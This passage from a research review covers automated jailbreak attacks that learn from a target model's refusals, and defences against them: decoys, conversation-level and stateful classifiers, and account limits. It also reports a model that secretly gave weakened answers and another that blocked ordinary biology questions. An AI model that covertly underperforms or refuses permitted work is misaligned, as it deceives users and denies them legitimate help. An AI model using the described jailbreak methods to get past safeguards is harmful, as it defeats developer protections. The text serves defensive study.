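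This diagnosis is narrower than the one a target can give. It identifies what is missing from a reply but not which instruction, observation or decision caused the omission. But it requires only the text of the reply, so an outsider could use it.

Tan and colleagues report that the method saves queries, and it needs few against weak targets. On the five small open models, raising the limit from ten queries to forty added only 2.4 percentage points to its success rate. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a harder target, its success rate rose from 14% with five queries to 31% with forty, compared with 25% for TAP at forty.

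The results for very small budgets give more reason to suspect that varied openings explain much of the method's lead. With five queries per request, the method beat the best alternative by 12 to 14 points on three of the models. If its six searches take turns, each of those five queries opened a different search, so none could use a diagnosis. The judge may also be better at picking the strongest of the five replies.

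Tan and colleagues ran two ablations, but neither kept the search and removed the diagnosis. PAIR and TAP also used a different judge, GPT-4o-mini.

One of them varied the score at which the search stops. A threshold of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, gave a success rate of 83.2% with 6.7 queries on average. Raising it to 0.7 gave 87.8% with 8.9 queries, and 0.8 gave 90.6% with 13.0. At 0.9 the attack used 22.3 queries and succeeded no more often. A low threshold saves queries partly by stopping at replies that an independent judge later rejects.

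In the other ablation, Tan and colleagues replaced the attacker, Mixtral, with the weaker Vicuna. With ten queries against Qwen2.5-7B, their method fell from 86% to 78%, PAIR from 57% to 37% and TAP from 76% to 32%. More informative feedback may make up for a weak attacker, as it did in Sabbaghi and colleagues' search. But Tan and colleagues' method also gives the attacker ready-made strategy instructions, which could have the same effect without any diagnosis.

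### What attackers keep from one goal to the next

The methods above use each diagnosis for a single goal. Other attackers keep what they learn, mostly approaches that worked, and reuse it on new goals.

*Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Mastermind. It practises on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and analyses its failures until an attack succeeds. It then stores a general description of the strategy without the details of the conversation. For a new goal, it starts from strategies that worked on similar goals and tries other combinations if those fail.

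Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time on 50 requests against GPT-5. A model that only wrote the next message succeeded on 30%. Adding a planner raised this to 46%, adding a component that checks each reply and explains what to change raised it to 56%, and adding stored strategies raised it to 66%. Ten points is only five requests, and the last step may also have allowed more tries, because it introduced the search over combinations. In a separate test of the strategy store's size, success with nothing stored was about 36% rather than 56%, so the store could add ten points or thirty. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

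*PLAGUE* (Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar, 2026) stores the plan and exact questions from each successful conversation, filed under its goal. When a new goal is similar in meaning, the attacker receives up to two of these plans as examples. Bhuiya and colleagues started from GOAT and added components in sequence, with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and a limit of six messages to the target. The table gives success rates for the better of two attempts.

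| Version | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Plus deletion of failed turns | 47.0% | 24.8% |
| Plus reflection | 59.0% | 25.7% |
| Plus planning | 58.2% | 31.0% |
| Plus stored plans | 66.2% | 31.8% |

Reflection, here giving the attacker a score and comments on its last message, added 12 points against o3 and less than one against Opus 4.1. Stored plans added 8.0 points against o3 and 0.8 against Opus 4.1. Most of the improvement against Opus 4.1 came from deleting failed turns from the target's conversation while keeping them in the attacker's memory, a combination that also worked well for Novikova and colleagues. The value of a diagnosis depends on the target, so results from one target are a poor basis for general claims about reflection.

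### When a low success rate comes from the attacker

If an attacker refuses to write half of its attacks, and 40% of the rest succeed, the measured success rate is 20%. A report that gives only the 20% figure understates by half how often the target failed to resist the attacks it received.

Something like this may have happened to Gemini in Kang and colleagues' experiment. When Chen and colleagues replayed stored injection attacks, an agent running Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable of the eight they tested. The attacks on it succeeded 55.7% of the time overall, and between 55% and 78% of the time in the four areas that Kang and colleagues later used. In the later experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the attacks on itself, and when both steps ran in separate sessions, only 26.8% succeeded, the lowest rate of the three agents. The newer model may be safer, and the tasks may differ. But Gemini's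 high refusal rate suggests that refusals by the attacker explain some of the gap. Poor information probably explains some of it too, since diagnosis by the target raised the rate to 43.0%.

Other researchers have had the same problem when choosing an attacker. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so the researchers trained their own attacker. It still refused at times and drifted off its objective, which they reported as a finding. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) found in *ATTCK-R* that only the Qwen3 models reliably acted as attackers. Llama 3.3 70B produced usable attacks for 16% to 21% of goals, and most of those were weak. Besides refusing outright, it sometimes returned correctly formatted output with no real attack, which a simple search for refusals would miss.

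Yet the same Llama model was a capable attacker in Mastermind. Li and colleagues measured success rates above 75% against ordinary targets when it wrote the individual messages. Its refusals therefore depend on its instructions and role. Its ability also varied by role. As the planner against GPT-5, it succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 65% for DeepSeek V3. An evaluator who had tried only Llama as the planner would have underestimated GPT-5's vulnerability by more than half.

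The attacker's occasional failure to propose an attack is another reason for a safety report to describe the attacker in detail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does part of this. It identifies the attacker as Shade, a system from the security company Gray Swan, explains that Gray Swan trained it on varied attack strategies, and gives its limit of 200 messages per scenario. Evaluators should also state what evidence the attacker had about each failure, including whether it could read tool calls or reasoning. They should count refused and empty proposals separately from failed attacks, because the target received no attack in those rounds.

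## How developers can resist an attacker that learns from refusals

Developers can make the target harder to persuade, for instance by training it on attacks from a system like GPT-Red. They can also disrupt the attacker's loop, which requires replies to learn from, a roughly accurate verdict on each attempt, enough tries and a model willing to write attacks. Most defences remove only one of these, so the attacker can still rely on the others.

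### Judging the whole conversation

A multi-turn attack can spread a harmful request over messages that each look innocent. As a countermeasure, Hagendorff and colleagues tested appending a fixed safety instruction to every message the target received, in a place the attacker could not edit. The instruction was to refuse firmly if any message so far had requested, encouraged or escalated harmful behaviour.

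They ran DeepSeek-R1, the attacker with the highest success rate in their main experiment, on ten randomly chosen requests. With nine targets and ten turns per conversation, only five of the 900 adversarial prompts drew a reply with the top harm score. With the suffix, the average harm score was 0.855, compared with 1.844 without it, and the mean maximum score was 2.552, compared with 4.019. The scores without the suffix seem to come from all 70 requests, so the choice of ten may explain part of the difference.

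The figure of five in 900 also overstates the protection. Those five replies came from between one and five of the ten requests, so R1's success rate with the suffix was between 10% and 50% on the measure that gave it 90% in the main experiment. That is still a large improvement from adding one paragraph of text.

Hagendorff and colleagues did not measure helpfulness, so the suffix's effect on ordinary users is unknown. A novelist who asks one dark question early in a conversation might get refusals for the rest of it. R1 also had no information about the suffix. An attacker that suspected one could start a new conversation after each refusal, as PAIR always does, so that the target would have no earlier messages to judge.

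### Keeping refusals on the record

Judging the whole conversation fails when an attacker deletes failed turns, because the target then receives only part of it. Novikova and colleagues, whose attack relies on such deletions, propose that the provider keep its own record of refused or abandoned exchanges, perhaps as a short safety summary, and make it available to the target or to a separate monitor. The attacker could still learn from refusals but could not remove them from the provider's record.

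Nobody seems to have tested this exact proposal, which Novikova and colleagues leave to future work. Their four-way comparison gives a rough idea of its potential effect. The success rate was 35.6% when refused turns stayed in the target's conversation and 51.1% when the program deleted them. If a server-side record affected the target as an ordinary history does, it might prevent about a third of the successes.

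A record of refused requests helps only if the provider can tell that a new request continues an old attempt, which an attacker could hide by changing accounts or approaching the subject differently. Applying the record strictly could also hurt honest users, since one mistaken refusal might make the model more likely to refuse their later requests. The record also raises privacy concerns because refused requests could be especially sensitive. The commentator Zvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that people who want to use Fable 5 must allow Anthropic to retain their data for 30 days, a condition some users will not accept.

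### How much a refusal should explain

A refusal that names the offending part of a prompt helps the attacker work out why the prompt failed. This suggests that refusals should be terse, but the evidence that their wording matters is indirect.

Zhao, Peng and colleagues argue in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) that ordinary refusals help attackers improve. They looked at 100 PAIR attacks on a target behind an input filter. Twelve had succeeded by the first step, 36 by the third and all 100 by the fifth. But the sample includes only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the total had to reach 100. Extra tries would also have added successes even if the attacker had ignored every refusal.

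Explanations of past failures helped Novikova and colleagues' attacker, but its own judge wrote them and could have done so even after a one-line refusal. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on agents, seeing the agent's actions and replies added 5 to 8 points to R1's success rate. Hiding the reasons for a refusal would probably lower an attacker's success rate by less than that, because the actions and replies contained much more than a reason. None of these experiments changed only the wording of a refusal.

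Refusing without explanation does not stop a patient attacker either. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026), PAIR received only word of whether a classifier had blocked each message, but still got past the classifier on 80% of 35 harmful requests. It had 9,600 queries for each request, over a hundred times as many as it was allowed in Chao and colleagues' original tests. Uninformative refusals may therefore increase the number of queries an attack needs without preventing it.

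An explanation lets users rephrase a harmless request, appeal against a mistake or look for help elsewhere, and people object strongly when they don't get one. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model, released in June 2026, gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics called it "secret sabotage", and within about a day the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

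The hidden safeguard was meant to limit help with AI development, so the episode does not test resistance to jailbreaks, but it does show the trade-off between telling users when they trigger a safeguard and avoiding false positives. In a statement quoted in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

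A reasonable compromise is to tell users that a safeguard has intervened and how to appeal, but not which words triggered it. Fable 5 now does roughly this. It tells the user when it blocks a request and passes the request to a less capable model, and Anthropic offers a feedback button and an appeal form. An attacker still learns that the attempt failed, but has to work out why.

### Misleading signs of success

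Instead of giving the attacker less information, a developer can give it false information. Zhao and colleagues' defence, ProAct, returns harmless decoys that look like successful jailbreaks:

1. A monitoring model checks whether the target has refused.
2. After a refusal, a second model receives a short summary of the topic and writes a reply that looks harmful but contains nothing useful.
3. A third model plays the part of the attacker's judge. If it is not fooled, it explains why, and the second model revises the decoy.
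4. The user receives the decoy in place of the refusal.

The defender thus runs its own loop of writing a decoy, having it judged and revising it. If the decoy also fools the real attacker's judge, the attacker's search stops without finding a working jailbreak, as TAP's did when it used a weak judge.

The table gives success rates on 100 requests from HarmBench without and with the decoys.

| Attack | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 32B with decoys | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini with decoys |
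|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 46% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| TAP | 67% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| X-Teaming | 99% | 64% | 54% | 29% |

Decoys worked much better against PAIR and TAP than against X-Teaming, which attacks through a conversation. On another set of requests, they reduced X-Teaming's success rate against Qwen2.5 32B only from 95% to 80%. One likely reason is that ProAct sends a decoy only after a refusal. It sends none during a gradual attack that never provokes a refusal, or when the target answers a harmful request.

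The measurement is a weak point. Zhao and colleagues took the success rates from the attack tools' own reports, which decoys are meant to corrupt, and the paper does not clearly explain how they separated decoys from real successes. A better judge might also recognize the decoys, although the one upgrade they tried, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5, made little difference. The decoys' average score fell from 4.80 to 4.52 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is full compliance.

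The defence adds only about 374 tokens of input and almost no output to ordinary requests, but about 1,476 tokens of input and 814 of output to malicious ones. Zhao and colleagues report that it has no effect on usefulness, because two models scored the same with and without it on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But IFEval consists of harmless tasks that models rarely refuse, so it does not cover the people the defence affects most, those whose legitimate questions the target wrongly refuses. They would receive fabricated answers and might act on them. This is arguably worse than Fable 5's weakened answers, which at least contained real information.

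Decoys would also mislead authorised testers unless the developer switched the decoys off or logged them. The attackers in the study had no reason to expect decoys. An attacker that expected them could check each apparent success more carefully before stopping. Two-stage judging like Franco's, in which a panel rechecks every success, would probably catch many decoys.

### Blocking the harmful answer

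A classifier can stop dangerous text even after the attacker has persuaded the target to write it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Claude wrote the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The system refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary conversations, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and used 23.7% more computing power.

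Those prompts were static, and people who could adapt did better. In a week-long public demonstration, 339 participants each got the system to answer at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but then four people did, one of them with a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that works on most or all questions in an area. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough to be harmful. Someone seeking a real weapon would lack that grader and have to find out by following the instructions, so a reliable judge may be the hardest part of the loop to obtain for this kind of harm.

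Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the prompt while the target is still writing. It can recognise a reply that looks innocent by itself. Reading everything with a capable model is expensive, and Hagendorff and colleagues thought that filtering replies with judges like theirs would be too slow and costly. Cunningham and colleagues avoided most of the cost by checking in two stages. In the production version, a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the target's internal activations, monitors every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of them to a stronger classifier, and a weighted sum then decides:

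$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Human red-teamers, who were offered rewards, attacked four versions of the system. To count as high-risk, a jailbreak had to make the system answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | High-risk jailbreaks | Red-team queries | Ordinary queries refused | Added computing cost, relative to first row |
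|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. The evidence on robustness is weaker, because the production version yielded only one high-risk jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. If its average jailbreak rate had been the same as the two-stage cascade's, there would have been about a 48% chance of finding at most one in 198,000 queries. At the separate classifiers' rate, that chance would have been about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues can reasonably call the production version their most robust, but more testing could change the ranking.

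The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073% of ordinary queries. The improvement over that version is modest, and two of the others refused even less.

No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Automated attacks have since beaten some deployed classifiers, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

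Developers can compensate for imperfect classifiers by blocking more requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says its classifiers have a "safety margin", which means they deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak may then only get requests within that margin through, and nothing dangerous. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic says that under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% above, since a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects.

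An average like this can hide a heavy burden on some users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" got a user downgraded to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related downgrades by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

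### Connecting repeated attempts

The defences described so far treat each conversation separately, and an attacker can start any number of them. Limiting the number of attempts works even against resampling. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, but only about a 5% chance if the developer closes the account after five failures.

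In 2025, Anthropic suggested monitoring for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and investigating them more closely. The public demonstration had no such monitoring. UK AISI notes that its automated attack ran on accounts exempt from bans, and that ordinary accounts would probably have lost access after repeated flags. Results from such tests therefore understate the difficulty for an outsider with one account. Neither source measures how many innocent users such monitoring would catch, though toxicologists and security engineers are likely to trigger classifiers more often than most people.

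Someone with twenty accounts gets the hundred attempts back. A provider can respond by looking for similar requests across all its traffic. Sabolić and colleagues call such a classifier *stateful*. An ordinary, *stateless* classifier $D$ sees only the current message, while a stateful one also uses a memory $M$ of earlier messages:

$$\text{stateless: } D(x_k), \qquad \text{stateful: } D(x_k, M_{k-1}), \quad M_k = U(M_{k-1}, x_k).$$

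Here $x_k$ is the latest message from any user, and $U$ updates the memory. The system they tested converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar messages together. Once a group contains five messages, a second model reads a sample of them and judges whether the group as a whole looks like an attack. If so, the system blocks every later message in that group. An attacker that keeps refining one idea tends to fill a single group, and after the block it learns nothing more from its failures.

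This lowered PAIR's success rate on the 35 requests from 80% to 9%. It also stopped Best-of-N. These rates count messages that got past the classifier, and the target model might still have refused some of them. Sabolić and colleagues also found that attackers adapted to the defence reached success rates of up to 100%.

The stateful system blocked 3.5% of benign messages, ten times the stateless system's 0.35%. One reason is that a blocked group can include innocent questions on the same subject. The researchers built the system by prompting general-purpose models, and a provider that trained classifiers for the task might do better. The design is also the closest thing to a test of Novikova and colleagues' proposal, since it keeps a record that the user cannot edit and prioritizes messages that the ordinary classifier blocked.

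### Repairing a safeguard quickly

Stored strategies like those of Mastermind and PLAGUE lose their value if the developer quickly fixes the weakness they exploit. *Rapid Response* (2024) studied how to adapt a defence after seeing only a few examples of a jailbreak. It proposed measuring the defence's success against the observed strategy, its success against unseen variants, and its refusals of harmless queries.

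Anthropic had to update Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 after Amazon researchers found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same work, so the danger was small, but it trained a new classifier within about two weeks. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

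The 99% figure covers only the first of the three questions in *Rapid Response*. Anthropic gives no figure for the variants an attacker will try after reading the new refusals, or for how many more harmless coding requests the classifier flags. A fast repair also depends on finding out about the jailbreak. Anthropic has opened a reward programme for reports and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, but neither helps with a technique that its discoverer keeps secret.

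### Models that decline to attack

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that developers should also train models not to take part in attacks on other models. Several experiments suggest this would be an obstacle for attackers. Rahman and colleagues found that when Llama 3.3 70B refused to act as the attacker, it often ignored the required output format too, which stopped the attack program. At other times it kept talking to the target without attempting a jailbreak. Extensive work on the prompts made this second problem less common, but not enough to make the model usable across the full set of goals.

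An attacker can switch to an uncensored open-weight model, as Franco did, or remove the safety training from an ordinary one, as Panfilov and colleagues did. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot restore the refusals in that copy. Different instructions may also be enough to stop a model from refusing, as Kritz and colleagues found with most of the models they tried.

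A model's refusal to act as the attacker still has some value, because it may stop people from using the strongest closed models to generate jailbreaks. In Panfilov and colleagues' data, an attacker much less capable than its target rarely succeeded. The protection lasts only as long as closed models remain more capable than the open ones that anybody can modify. It is best seen as a way to slow casual attackers and make attacks harder for the rest.

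Meanwhile, people with permission to test a system lose a useful tool. Conventional cybersecurity already has this problem. Anthropic lists penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties among the activities that Fable 5 should block until it can limit them to "known good actors". Security professionals do this work routinely. Authorisation distinguishes it from crime, but a model cannot easily verify authorisation from a prompt.

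Verified access would solve part of the problem. Anthropic gives a small group of organisations Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with safeguards lifted in some areas. Independent researchers and small companies may find it harder to qualify for such access, so they would probably depend on open models for longer.

### Testing a defence against an informed attacker

Most defences look good against attacks written before the defences existed. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a prompt filter, distinguishes attackers who don't know there is a defence, those who know there is one but not its exact rule, and those who know the rule and optimise against it. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they test only the first kind of attacker, and the paper does not claim robustness against the third. The tests of the safety suffix and the decoys have the same limit. Sabolić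 and colleagues show how large the difference between results for ordinary and adapted attacks can be.

A developer can deliberately give testers detailed knowledge of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave these government bodies details of the safeguards' architecture, the classifiers' scores in real time, and versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then add one safeguard at a time to see what each contributed. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one. One of their findings led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single weakness.

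Testers with this much access find more jailbreaks than outsiders would, so their success rate overstates the immediate risk. It is still the safer number to plan around, since details of a defence can leak and attackers can infer some of them from refusals. Ideally, a developer would publish results for attackers with and without this access.

The attacker's budget in a test has to match what the defence is meant to limit. For a classifier that judges one exchange at a time, the main figures to report are the number of queries and the hours of work, and Cunningham and colleagues report both. For account monitoring, a tester also needs to state how many accounts the attacker had and whether the provider could close them. If the defence uses decoys, the attacker should be free to continue after an apparent success. A judge that did not guide the search should then assess the final result,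 because otherwise the test measures how easily the guiding judge makes mistakes.

Any defence can cut an attack's success rate to zero by refusing everything, so the same test has to include harmless requests. A random sample of traffic is not enough. Fable 5, for example, had a low overall trigger rate but blocked almost all biology questions. Testers need a separate set of legitimate requests close to the forbidden subject, ideally written by people who work in the field.

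Two defences are easiest to compare when they refuse the same share of harmless requests. To compare separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted both until they refused 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations. Without the adjustment, the exchange classifier might have done better just by being stricter.
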